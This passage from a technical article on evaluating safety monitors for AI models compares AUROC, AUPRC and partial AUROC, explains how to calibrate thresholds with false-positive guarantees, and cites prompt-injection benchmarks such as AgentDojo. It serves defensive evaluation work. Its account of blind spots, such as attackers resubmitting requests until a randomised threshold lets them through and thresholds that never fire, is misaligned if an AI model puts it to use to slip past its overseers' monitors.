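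Monitor B scores every attack above the lower 80% of negatives, and above a random negative from the top 20% half the time, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. At an FPR of 1%, it flags 5% of the top 20% of negatives and catches 5% of attacks. At 95% recall, it flags 95% of that top 20%, or 19% of all negatives.

B has the higher AUROC and the lower FPR at 95% recall, but A has ten times the recall at 1% FPR and a higher AUPRC when attacks are rare. In the service with 100 harmful requests among a million, A can catch 50 with no false alarms, while B can catch all 100 with about 200,000 false alarms. Each of the 50 extra catches adds about 4,000 false alarms, so A is better for any operator who considers a miss less bad than 4,000 false alarms. B would be useful only as a first-stage filter or where a miss would be catastrophic.

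Either monitor can rank higher because their ROC curves cross. A's curve starts at 50% recall and rises in a straight line to the top right corner. B's curve starts at zero and reaches 100% recall at an FPR of 20%. The curves meet at an FPR of 11%, where both monitors have a recall of 56%. A has higher recall below that FPR, and B has higher recall above it until both reach 100%. The range where B is higher covers 89% of the horizontal axis, so B has the larger area under its curve.

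If one monitor's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, that monitor has higher recall at every FPR, lower FPR at every recall, and higher AUROC, so these metrics all rank the two monitors the same way. It also has lower expected loss, however misses and false alarms are weighted. In the normal model with equal spreads, curves never cross, so AUROC is enough to rank monitors at any operating point.

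Hand expects curves to cross in many practical comparisons, since researchers tend to compare classifiers of similar quality, often successive versions of the same one. He cites a 1998 study by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, who compared a variety of classifiers on ten standard datasets. Only one dataset had a classifier whose curve was highest everywhere. An evaluator with the scores can plot both curves and compare them below the FPR cap, but a reader with only the two AUROCs can't tell whether the curves cross.

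AUROC can also understate what a monitor can do, because an operator can combine two thresholds. In the table of ten requests, flagging the top five gives a recall of 75% and an FPR of 33%. If the operator instead chooses at random, for each request, between the thresholds that flag the top four and the top seven, recall averages 87.5% and FPR still averages 33%. Hand describes this method as a way to reach any point on the straight line between two points of an ROC curve. The highest boundary these lines can form is the curve's convex hull. For the ten requests, the area under the hull is 0.875, compared with an AUROC of 0.79.

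Choosing randomly between two thresholds is less suitable for a security monitor, because an attacker can resubmit the same request until the monitor applies the higher one. But the convex hull still matters for the theory of AUROC, since an operator minimizing expected loss never needs a point below it.

### Does AUROC imply inconsistent costs?

Hand's main objection to AUROC is that it weighs misses against false alarms differently for each classifier. Suppose an operator doesn't yet know how bad a miss will be relative to a false alarm, but can assign a probability to each possible ratio of the two. For each ratio, the operator will choose the threshold with the lowest loss. The classifier's expected loss is the average of these lowest losses, weighted by the probabilities of the ratios.

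Hand shows that, for a curve without dips, one minus the AUROC is proportional to an average of this kind. But the weights on the cost ratios come from the classifier's own scores, so two classifiers generally get different weights. When a curve has dips, the same result holds for the area under its convex hull.

Monitors A and B show how large the difference can be. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the AUROC of A corresponds to putting 75% of the weight on the view that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The AUROC of B corresponds to putting 60% of the weight on the view that a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss. In each case, the remaining weight falls on extreme views that treat one kind of error as harmless. An operator who held the first view about A and the second about B would be inconsistent, because the harm from a missed attack doesn't depend on which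 monitor missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, and deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier, ideally based on the researcher's knowledge of the problem. The default is the symmetric Beta(2,2) distribution, which gives the most weight to equal costs and none to the extremes. H is 1 for perfect separation and 0 when the two classes have identical scores.

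AUROC and H can rank classifiers differently. Hand compared two simple models that predict whether a bank customer will turn out good or bad, using a small set of customers. The second model had a higher AUROC than the first (0.591 versus 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 versus 0.038). Both models are so weak that the reversal has little practical importance.

A symmetric default doesn't suit a monitor, because attacks are rare and misclassification costs are very unequal. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaces it with an asymmetric default for unbalanced classes, which becomes Beta(2,2) when the classes are the same size. According to the paper, no choice of weights can be fully objective across all problems.

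Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result assumes the operator always finds the threshold that minimizes misclassification cost. They consider this assumption too optimistic, partly because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They also point out that AUROC is usually interpreted as the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, and that this interpretation doesn't involve costs and isn't affected by Hand's objection.

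They then derive AUROC from a different assumption. The operator picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, regardless of the costs. Every balance between the two errors, combining their costs with the class proportions, is equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1,

expected loss = 1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2.

This formula is the same for every classifier. It gives a loss of 0.375 for Monitor A and 0.30 for Monitor B. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 0.25, because a threshold chosen at random is often a bad one.

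Flach and colleagues also argue that H is a small variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, a plot of the lowest achievable loss against the balance between the two errors. They consider Hand's weights no better justified than treating all balances as equally likely.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accept that AUROC is consistent when something outside the classifier determines the share of cases to flag. For example, a bank may have only enough staff to investigate a certain proportion of transactions. But they say that using AUROC then amounts to assuming that the bank is as likely to investigate almost all transactions as hardly any. If the bank already knows the proportion, they recommend counting the errors at the threshold that flags that proportion.

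*A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) connects the choice of metric to how the operator will set the threshold. It compares a naive Bayes classifier (AUROC 0.791) with a decision tree (AUROC 0.671) and calculates the expected loss of each, averaged over all cost proportions.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
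| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At a score equal to the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share flagged equals the cost proportion | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes classifier ranks cases better than the decision tree, but its scores are poor estimates of probability. An operator who treats the scores as probabilities therefore does better with the tree, while one who sets the threshold by the share of cases to flag does better with naive Bayes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that AUROC is the appropriate metric when the threshold is set by the share flagged. They add that many people in machine learning have misread Hand as proving that AUROC is fundamentally flawed, when his objection applies only to operators who choose the threshold that minimizes expected loss.

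An operator with a fixed number of reviewers sets the threshold by the share of traffic flagged, so the reply to Hand works for many monitors. That reply makes AUROC consistent, but not necessarily relevant. The operator may be able to flag only 0.1% of traffic, whereas AUROC gives equal weight to every share up to 100%, including the half of that range in which most traffic is flagged. Hand and Anagnostopoulos are right on this point, and an evaluator who knows the limit on alarms should measure recall at that limit.

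### The case for reporting AUROC

AUROC is useful when the limit on alarms is unknown. It requires no threshold and no estimate of how serious each type of error is, so two researchers with the same scores will get the same number, an advantage Hand also acknowledges. Because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, it also allows comparisons between test sets with different proportions of positive and negative cases, as long as the cases within each class are similar.

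AUROC also uses more of the data. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, it compares 100,000 pairs. Recall at an FPR of 1% depends on a threshold set by about ten of the highest-scoring negatives, and a few unusual requests among them can shift that threshold substantially. At an FPR of 0.1%, a single negative determines the threshold.

Beam tested how well AUROC and AUPRC can distinguish between classifiers of similar quality. He simulated test sets of 10,000 cases from the normal model, with prevalences from 1% to 50%, and drew 10,000 samples for each of four levels of quality. To compare the metrics, he converted the 95% intervals for AUPRC to the AUROC scale. The AUPRC intervals were typically about 10% wider, and about 30% wider for weak classifiers with rare positives. AUPRC did better only when the classifier's AUROC was 0.95 and the prevalence was 20% or less, as can happen when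 a good monitor is tested on mostly harmless traffic.

On the hospital data, with 69,973 records and 6,277 readmissions, AUROC had a larger advantage. Its interval was 0.014 wide, and the converted AUPRC interval was 0.025 wide. The model was weak, with an AUROC of 0.646, so the result fits the pattern in the simulations.

AUROC also usually varies less between samples than recall at a fixed FPR, partly because the two metrics are on different scales. In Beam's simulation with 100 positives among 10,000 cases and a true AUROC of 0.95, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.929 to 0.967. In the normal model, that narrow interval corresponds to recalls from 40% to 61% at an FPR of 1%. Measuring recall directly on the same number of cases would give an interval of about 40% to 60%, without assuming that the scores are normal. If the operator cares about recall at 1% FPR and has thousands of negatives,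 measuring AUROC instead gains almost nothing. AUROC has a larger advantage when negatives are scarce or the FPR cap is very strict.

Beam suggests using one metric to search for a good model and another to describe the final one. In most of his simulated conditions, a developer who wants the highest AUPRC should still compare candidates by AUROC, because it detects small improvements more reliably, and then report the winner's AUPRC. A monitor's developer could likewise compare many small changes by AUROC and judge the result by recall at the FPR cap. This works as long as improvements raise the whole ROC curve. If the candidates differ as Monitors A and B do, a developer who chooses by AUROC will pick B and then measure a recall of 5% at the cap, when A would have reached 50%.

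## Precision-recall area and partial ROC area

AUROC gives equal weight to every FPR, but most operators can use only very low ones. Two common metrics put more weight on strict thresholds. AUPRC replaces the FPR with precision, and partial AUROC measures the area under only part of the ROC curve.

### How AUPRC weights mistakes

*Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (Boyd, Eng and Page, 2013) describes AUPRC as the expected share of positives among the cases that score above a randomly chosen positive.

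McDermott and colleagues rewrite AUPRC in a form that is easy to compare with AUROC. If p is the prevalence, false alarms make up (1 − p) × FPR of all cases. Dividing this by the share of all cases flagged gives the share of alarms that are false, and precision is one minus that share. Averaging over the positives gives the formula for AUPRC in their Theorem 1:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged).

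AUROC weights the FPR at each threshold equally, while AUPRC weights it by the inverse of the share of cases flagged. The weight is 1,000 at a threshold that flags 0.1% of cases and 2 at one that flags half. In the table of ten requests, the FPR is 17% at both C and D, but it lowers precision by 33 points at C, where the monitor has flagged three requests, and by 25 points at D, where the monitor has flagged four.

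Theorem 2 concerns the smallest possible mistake, a negative that scores just above a positive with no other case between them. Suppose the positive has rank k from the top and t of the first k cases are positives. Swapping the two cases moves the positive up to rank k − 1, so precision at that positive rises from t/k to t/(k − 1). Precision at every other positive stays the same. The gain is therefore

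increase in AUPRC = t / (k × (k − 1) × number of positives).

Swapping B and C raises the AUPRC of the ten requests by 0.083, while swapping F and G raises it by only 0.024, although both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount.

Correcting a higher-scoring mistake raises AUPRC more if precision falls steadily down the ranking, but not in every case, contrary to Theorem 2. The theorem's proof treats the gain as depending only on the share flagged, but the formula above also includes t. Suppose a monitor ranks ten harmless requests first, then ten harmful ones, one harmless and one harmful. Swapping the requests at ranks 10 and 11 corrects the higher mistake and adds 0.0008 to AUPRC, while swapping those at ranks 21 and 22 corrects the lower one and adds 0.0022. A monitor that gives its highest scores to requests from professional security testers could produce such a ranking.

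### Is AUPRC better when positives are rare?

Many papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially deceptive in this situation, because many false positives can still amount to a low FPR. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare positives, adds that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUROC.

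Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The top 1% of harmless requests score above every harmful one, and the rest score below all the harmful ones. AUROC is 0.99 and AUPRC is 0.005. If a better monitor reduces that 1% to 0.1%, the operator gets about 1,000 false alarms before the first catch instead of 10,000. AUROC rises only to 0.999, while AUPRC rises ninefold to 0.047.

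McDermott and colleagues reply that the level of a metric matters little when comparing classifiers. Both metrics rank the second monitor higher. The choice between them matters only when they rank classifiers differently, and then it depends on which mistakes are most important to correct. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparisons with no particular use in mind. They also recommend it when misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low and correcting mistakes near the top of the ranking won't prevent any misses. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising drug molecules.

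They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for rare positives. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only sources that don't make the claim. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), the source cited most often, argues that the precision-recall curve is more informative for rare positives but doesn't recommend the area under it over AUROC. An operator can use a curve to choose a suitable threshold, but can't choose one from the area alone.

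Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also see no reason to call AUROC misleading. In their view, AUROC measures how well scores separate the two classes, but no AUROC value can show that a model is useful at any prevalence. They object to AUPRC because it ignores true negatives and mixes separation with prevalence.

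McDermott and colleagues' advice doesn't clearly favor one metric for a monitor. Missing an attack can do serious harm, which favors AUROC, but attacks are so rare that the threshold still has to be high. That makes monitoring resemble information retrieval, the main use case for AUPRC, where a person works down a ranked list and stops long before the end. Beam gives the example of a health system that can help only its sickest patients. If reviewers read only the top 0.1% of traffic, correcting a mistake in the middle of the ranking doesn't help them.

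*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) recommends AUPRC for predicting missing connections in a network, a task similar to retrieval. With ten negatives for each positive, AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the prediction methods very differently. The paper prefers AUPRC to precision at a single threshold because AUPRC covers all thresholds. But AUROC also covers all thresholds, and the difference in rankings doesn't show which metric is right.

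AUPRC also includes thresholds that no reviewer would use, since it gives every level of recall equal weight. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUPRC for applications that must limit the share of false alarms among flagged cases, and measures recall under that limit instead. At 1% prevalence, Monitor A from the previous section can catch half of all attacks with at least half of its alarms correct, while Monitor B's precision never exceeds 5% at any threshold.

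### Groups with different prevalences

McDermott and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that AUPRC can favour a group in which positives are more common. Suppose positives are very rare in one group and the scores there are calibrated, so that 30% of cases with a score of 0.3 are positives. The share of this group that scores above 0.3 can't exceed its prevalence divided by 0.3. As the prevalence approaches zero, high scores in the group disappear, and the highest-scoring mistakes are almost all in the other group. By Theorem 2, correcting those mistakes raises AUPRC most, so the exception to that theorem applies here too.

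They tested this in simulations with two groups of equal size, with prevalences of 5% and 1%. In the first simulation, they corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps, each time choosing a correction that raised the selected metric most. In the second, they repeatedly generated random small changes to the ranking and kept the best. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC mainly improved the higher-prevalence group, and in the second simulation it lowered AUROC in the other group. The second simulation used only 100 cases per group, so the group with 1% prevalence had about one positive.

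The results on real data were weaker than in the simulations. The team trained many models on four datasets (income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care) and compared groups by sex and by race. They checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to perform better on the group with more positives, and whether this tendency was stronger for AUPRC than for AUROC. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the difference between the metrics grew with the prevalence ratio (a rank correlation of 0.905 across eight comparisons). The largest ratio was 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulations.

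For a monitor, the groups could be topics. If one in a hundred cybersecurity requests is harmful but only one in ten thousand biology requests is, a developer who selects monitors by AUPRC may improve detection of cyberattacks and neglect biological weapons. Measuring recall separately for each topic would reveal this.

### The same two monitors at different prevalences

AUPRC can reverse its ranking of two monitors when only the prevalence changes. Suppose Monitor A perfectly detects half of all attacks but can't distinguish the rest from harmless requests, while Monitor B separates attacks from all harmless requests except the 20% on the same topic. At recall r, Monitor A's FPR is 0 up to r = 0.5 and 2r − 1 above that, and Monitor B's is 0.2r. Putting these into the formula for precision and averaging over all recall levels gives the following AUPRC values.

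| Prevalence | AUPRC of Monitor A | AUPRC of Monitor B | AUPRC of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

By AUPRC, B is slightly better on a balanced test set, and A is about ten times better at 1% prevalence. The order reverses at about 43% prevalence. B has the higher AUROC at every prevalence. McDermott and colleagues say the choice between the metrics depends on the intended use, not on class imbalance. But imbalance affects how much AUPRC differs from AUROC, and computing AUPRC on a balanced test set removes most of the extra weight it gives to strict thresholds.

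Davis and Goadrich prove that such reversals can happen only when the curves cross. At the same recall, two monitors have caught the same number of positives, so the one with fewer false positives has both a lower FPR and a higher precision. If one monitor's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa. Both areas then rank the monitors in the same order at any prevalence. In Davis and Goadrich's example of crossing curves, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has a higher AUROC of 0.875 but a much lower AUPRC of 0.038.

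The random baseline also makes AUPRCs from different datasets hard to compare. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports tests of random scores at many class ratios. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset in which most cases were positives, random scores could reach an AUPRC of 0.90. Their AUROC averaged about 0.5 at every ratio, although a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance.

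### Recomputing precision for deployment

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes how researchers often cause this by keeping every rare positive and discarding most of the negatives, which makes precision look too high. An evaluator can correct for this without collecting new data by measuring recall and FPR at each threshold and putting them into the formula for precision in the first section, along with the prevalence expected in deployment. Averaging the new precisions over the positives gives the AUPRC at that prevalence.

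Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked this method on simulated data. He measured a classifier on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives and predicted its precision-recall curve for one positive per ten negatives. The prediction closely matched the curve he measured with 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) suggests plotting precision against prevalence on a logarithmic scale, and uses a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.1% as an example. Its precision is 99.8% on a balanced test set, 86% at a prevalence of 1%, 38% at 0.1% and 6% at 0.01%. An operator who isn't sure how common attacks are can use the plot to see the precision across the range of plausible prevalences.

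The correction assumes that harmless requests in the test set resemble those in deployment, and it requires enough of them to measure a low FPR. If a monitor catches half of all attacks with no false positives among 1,000 harmless requests, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence. But zero false positives in 1,000 is consistent with a true FPR of up to about 0.3%. At a prevalence of 0.01%, an FPR of 0.3% would mean a precision of less than 2%.

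### Errors in estimating AUPRC

The AUPRC can also depend on how the evaluator's software interpolates between points. Davis and Goadrich consider a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives and a classifier with one known operating point, at 2% recall and 100% precision. Joining that point to the end of the curve with a straight line gives an AUPRC of 0.50. Interpolating the counts of true and false positives, as in the first section's ten-request example, gives 0.031.

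Small samples cause further errors, especially at the left end of the curve, where precision depends on a handful of cases. Swapping A and B in the table of ten requests would put a harmless request first and lower AUPRC from 0.75 to 0.62, while AUROC would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Boyd and colleagues compared eight ways of estimating AUPRC on simulated data. With ten positives among 100 cases, most of the methods overestimated AUPRC on average. A method based on the convex hull of the ROC curve still overestimated it with 10,000 cases, probably because it selects the thresholds that happen to do best on the test data. Boyd and colleagues recommend three methods, including the average precision used here.

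### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC avoids the dependence on prevalence because it uses only recall and FPR. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) defines a normalised version for FPRs between α and β:

partial AUROC = (area under the ROC curve from α to β) / (β − α).

Partial AUROC is the average recall over the chosen range of FPRs. When the range starts at zero (α = 0), an evaluator can compute it by keeping only the highest-scoring negatives and counting how often positives outscore them. In the ten-request example, limiting the FPR to a third keeps two negatives, B and E. One positive outscores B and three outscore E, so the positive scores higher in 4 of 8 pairs and partial AUROC is 0.50. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) uses the same calculation with an FPR limit of 10% to evaluate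 detectors of unusual machine sounds.

For FPRs up to 1%, partial AUROC is 0.50 for Monitor A and 0.025 for Monitor B. Other forms of the metric give very different numbers. Without the division, the areas are 0.005 and 0.00025. The Python library scikit-learn rescales the area so that random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. With an upper limit of f on the FPR, the formula is

rescaled partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (area − f²/2) / (f − f²/2)),

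which gives 0.75 for A and 0.51 for B. A reader therefore needs to know both the range and the normalisation. In the normalised version without this rescaling, random scores give f/2, or 0.005 for a limit of 1%.

An evaluator can also restrict recall. The normalised area for recalls from r to 100% is the average share of negatives that the monitor does not flag over that range. Van Calster and colleagues calculate an unnormalised version for a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC is 0.91, and the area for recalls above 80% is 0.14 out of a possible 0.20. Dividing the two areas gives 0.70, so the model wrongly flags an average of 30% of benign tumours over that range. For recalls of 90% or more, the normalised value is 0.10 for Monitor A and 0.81 for Monitor B, which reverses their ranking at low FPRs. *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022)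 also describes a two-way version that restricts both FPR and recall. Both monitors would get zero with an FPR of at most 1% and a recall of at least 90%.

Partial AUROC puts a much tighter lower bound on recall at the top of its FPR range than AUROC does. Recall never falls as the FPR rises, so a normalised value of 0.80 for FPRs up to 1% guarantees a recall of at least 80% at 1%. But it gives little information about stricter thresholds, because 90% of the range lies between 0.1% and 1%. Suppose one monitor has a recall of 50% at every FPR up to 1%, and another has zero recall below 0.5% and perfect recall above it. Both have a partial AUROC of 0.50. With a budget of 1,000 false alarms a day in the million-request service, the first monitor catches 50 attacks and the second catches none.

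Van Calster and colleagues object that a fixed minimum recall or maximum FPR has no basis in decision theory, since the best threshold also depends on prevalence and on how harmful each kind of error is. The objection is strong in medicine, where a doctor can often order another test if it is worthwhile. It is weaker for a monitor with a fixed number of reviewers, because almost all traffic is harmless, so the review budget largely determines the highest FPR the operator can use.

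Averaging recall over a range of FPRs is most useful when the FPR limit is uncertain. The average also usually varies less between samples than recall at a single FPR, but the improvement is modest. With 1,000 negatives, partial AUROC for FPRs up to 1% still depends on only the ten highest-scoring ones.

### Which question each metric answers

| Metric | Question | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
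| AUROC | How often does a random positive outscore a random negative? | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC at 1% prevalence | With the threshold at the score of a random positive, what share of alarms is correct on average? | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR 0–1% | What is the average recall over all FPRs up to 1%? | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| Partial AUROC, recall 90–100% | What share of negatives does the monitor leave alone, averaged over recalls of 90% or more? | 0.10 | 0.81 |

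AUPRC suits a developer who can estimate how common attacks will be and expects reviewers to work down a ranked list with no fixed stopping point. Partial AUROC over low FPRs suits a developer who knows roughly the limit on false alarms but not how common attacks will be. An operator who has already chosen a limit needs the recall at that limit, and the precision at the expected prevalence to plan the reviewers' work.

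## Setting the threshold and checking the error rates it delivers

An operator who accepts an FPR of 1% still needs a threshold that produces about 1% on future traffic. The evaluator has to choose the threshold from a sample, and the FPR in later use will differ from the FPR in that sample. Gao recommends doing this work in a fixed order.

1. Declare the alarm unit, such as a request or a whole task.
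2. Split the data into training, calibration and test sets, keeping everything from one independent unit in the same set.
3. Train the monitor on the training set and choose the threshold on the calibration set.
4. Lock the threshold, together with the model and the aggregation rule.
5. Run the monitor once on the test set, and report the recall and FPR there.

The split matters because near-copies of training cases make the test too easy. In one public dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, so he reported separate results for the other 762. If an evaluator moves the threshold because of a disappointing test result, the test set has become a second calibration set, and the next test needs new data.

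### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmless requests, and the evaluator picks the lowest threshold that flags at most one of them. The threshold then equals the second-highest score, and the measured FPR is 1%. But a new harmless request is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, and it is flagged if it ranks first or second. The expected FPR is 2/101, or about 2%.

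The recall measured at that threshold is also biased upward. In the normal model with an AUROC of 0.95, recall is 61% at an FPR of 2% but 50% at 1%. With 1,000 harmless requests, the expected FPR would be 1.1%, so the bias shrinks as the test set grows. The bias is larger when the evaluator also uses the test set to choose between monitors or aggregation rules, because the choice partly reflects luck on those cases.

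FPR at 95% recall has a similar problem when it is read from a test curve. The evaluator adjusts the threshold until the monitor catches exactly 95% of the test positives, which nobody can do in deployment. If the evaluator instead fixes a threshold that catches 95 of 100 calibration positives, the true recall will be between about 90% and 97% in nine out of ten such samples. Across that range, the FPR in the same normal model runs from 15% to 35%, compared with 25% at exactly 95% recall.

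The figure from the curve is still useful for comparing monitors. For a locked threshold, the evaluator should report FPR and recall together, because a low FPR may only mean that the threshold was set too high and the monitor misses more attacks.

### How many negatives a guarantee needs

Choosing the threshold on separate data removes the bias in the test result, but the true FPR can still exceed the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them negatives. For each dataset they chose the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. The true FPR was below 5% for only about half the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

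One way to set the threshold comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one error rate and minimises the other. The evaluator sorts the scores of n calibration negatives, uses the kth lowest as the threshold, and flags only inputs that score above it. The evaluator chooses k so that the probability of the false positive rate (FPR) exceeding a limit α is at most δ.

Let s be the score that exactly a share α of all negatives exceed. The threshold breaks the limit only if it is below s, which means that at least k of the n calibration negatives scored below s. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the count follows a binomial distribution:

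chance of exceeding the limit = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The evaluator uses the smallest k for which this chance is at most δ.

The strictest available threshold is the highest calibration score, where k = n. It breaks the limit only if all n negatives scored below s, which has probability (1 − α)^n. A guarantee is therefore possible only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

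n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

| Limit on the FPR | Negatives needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A tenfold stricter limit needs about ten times as many negatives. (Tong and colleagues list 45 for a limit of 10% at 95% confidence, but that is the value for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence.)

The minimum sample is enough for a guarantee, but a larger sample allows higher recall. The next table shows the effect of more data when the limit is 1%, again using the normal model with an AUROC of 0.95.

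| Calibration negatives | Most that the threshold may flag | Average true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 47% |

With exactly 1% FPR the recall would be 50%, so 10,000 negatives recover most of what the guarantee costs.

Tong and colleagues note that the two classes can be swapped, so the formula also works for an operator who fixes recall. A recall of at least 95% means a miss rate of at most 5%. If the threshold is the lowest score among n independent calibration positives, and the monitor flags everything at or above it, the true miss rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95^n. The evaluator therefore needs 59 positives to be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is at least 99%. With only 59, the lowest-scoring attack in the calibration set determines the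 threshold, and the FPR may be far too high for the monitor to be usable.

The formula applies to independent cases, and 59 rewordings of one harmless request are much closer to one case than to 59. In one of Gao's experiments, on agents using business software, the calibration negatives came from only 23 independent task templates, too few for a limit of 10%. In that situation his procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor raises no alarms and its measured FPR would be zero. He treats the result as missing because a monitor that is switched off would also have an FPR of zero.

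Tied scores make an FPR limit harder to use. If a monitor rates tasks from 1 to 10, and 3% of harmless tasks get a 10, no threshold has an FPR between 0% and 3%. Flagging only scores above the threshold keeps the guarantee valid, but with a limit below 3%, this monitor would never raise an alarm. Averaging several ratings, as Pramod and colleagues do, gives finer scores.

A guarantee also requires calibration cases and later cases to come from the same distribution, and the test in step 5 can reveal when they don't. Gao set a threshold for an FPR of at most 10% on 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents. On the test set, that threshold flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result that high would have been about 0.2%. More calibration data of the same kind would not have fixed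 the mismatch.

### False alarms per step and per task

An agent's monitor may score every step of a task, while a reviewer investigates the task as a whole. If a harmless task has n steps, each with an independent false-alarm probability p, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If false positives are independent across steps, an FPR of 5% per step becomes 40% per task over ten steps and 64% over twenty. When an operator has to review every flagged task, an evaluator who reports only the per-step rate understates the workload eightfold or more.

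To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.5% per step. This holds only if the steps are independent and every task has the same length. With independent steps, the same FPR gives a fifty-step task a 22% chance of a false alarm. Steps in the same task also tend to resemble each other, so their false alarms may not be independent. If an unusual but harmless task triggers an alarm at every step, and other tasks trigger none, the per-step and per-task rates are equal. Without any assumption about dependence, the false-alarm rate for tasks of n steps can be anywhere from the per-step FPR, p, to n × p, up to 100%.

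The evaluator can avoid this problem by taking the highest score in each harmless task and setting the threshold from those maxima. The order-statistic guarantee then applies to tasks, and a limit of 5% requires 59 independent tasks, however many steps they contain. The calibration tasks should be about as long as those in deployment.

The choice of unit can change the result even when the scores stay the same. Gao's unit for AgentDojo was a set of ten attempts at the same case, which suits a system that retries its tasks. A system that runs each task once, or stops at the first alarm, would need its own threshold and test.

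### Guarantees for monitors that run while a model writes

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to monitors that score an answer or conversation while it is still in progress. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score crosses a single fixed threshold. A false alarm at any step counts once against the whole sequence, so the limit already applies per sequence, which is the right unit.

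They compare two kinds of guarantee. Conformal risk control limits the average FPR over all the calibration sets the evaluator could have drawn. For n harmless calibration sequences, the evaluator chooses the lowest threshold on suspicion that satisfies

(false alarms on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 1,000 harmless sequences and a limit of 1%, a threshold that controls the average FPR across calibration sets may flag nine sequences, while the high-probability guarantee derived above allows only four. With the looser threshold, about 46% of calibration sets would lead to a true FPR above 1%, offset by others that lead to a lower one. An operator sets the threshold from only one calibration set, so the high-probability version is better when exceeding the limit would have serious consequences. Schirmer and colleagues also recommend it for that situation, if there is enough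 data.

The same method can set a threshold for a target recall. The evaluator counts misses on harmful calibration sequences instead of false alarms on harmless ones, and chooses the highest threshold that keeps misses within the limit. This guarantee is weaker in practice because new attacks may not resemble those used for calibration.

In experiments on wrong solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, the measured false-alarm rates were consistent with both guarantees. The single threshold also caught failures earlier than *E-valuator*, a more complicated method that trains a separate model for each step, although *E-valuator* caught more of them in some tests. But the false-alarm limits in the mathematics experiments were 5% or higher, far above what most operators can accept, so the results provide little evidence about thresholds at 0.1%.

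Calibration also can't make up for weak scores. On one set of mathematics problems, a separate model that rates each step of a solution caught over 90% of the wrong answers at a limit of about 30%. The confidence of the model that wrote the solutions caught about 50%, with similar false-alarm rates.

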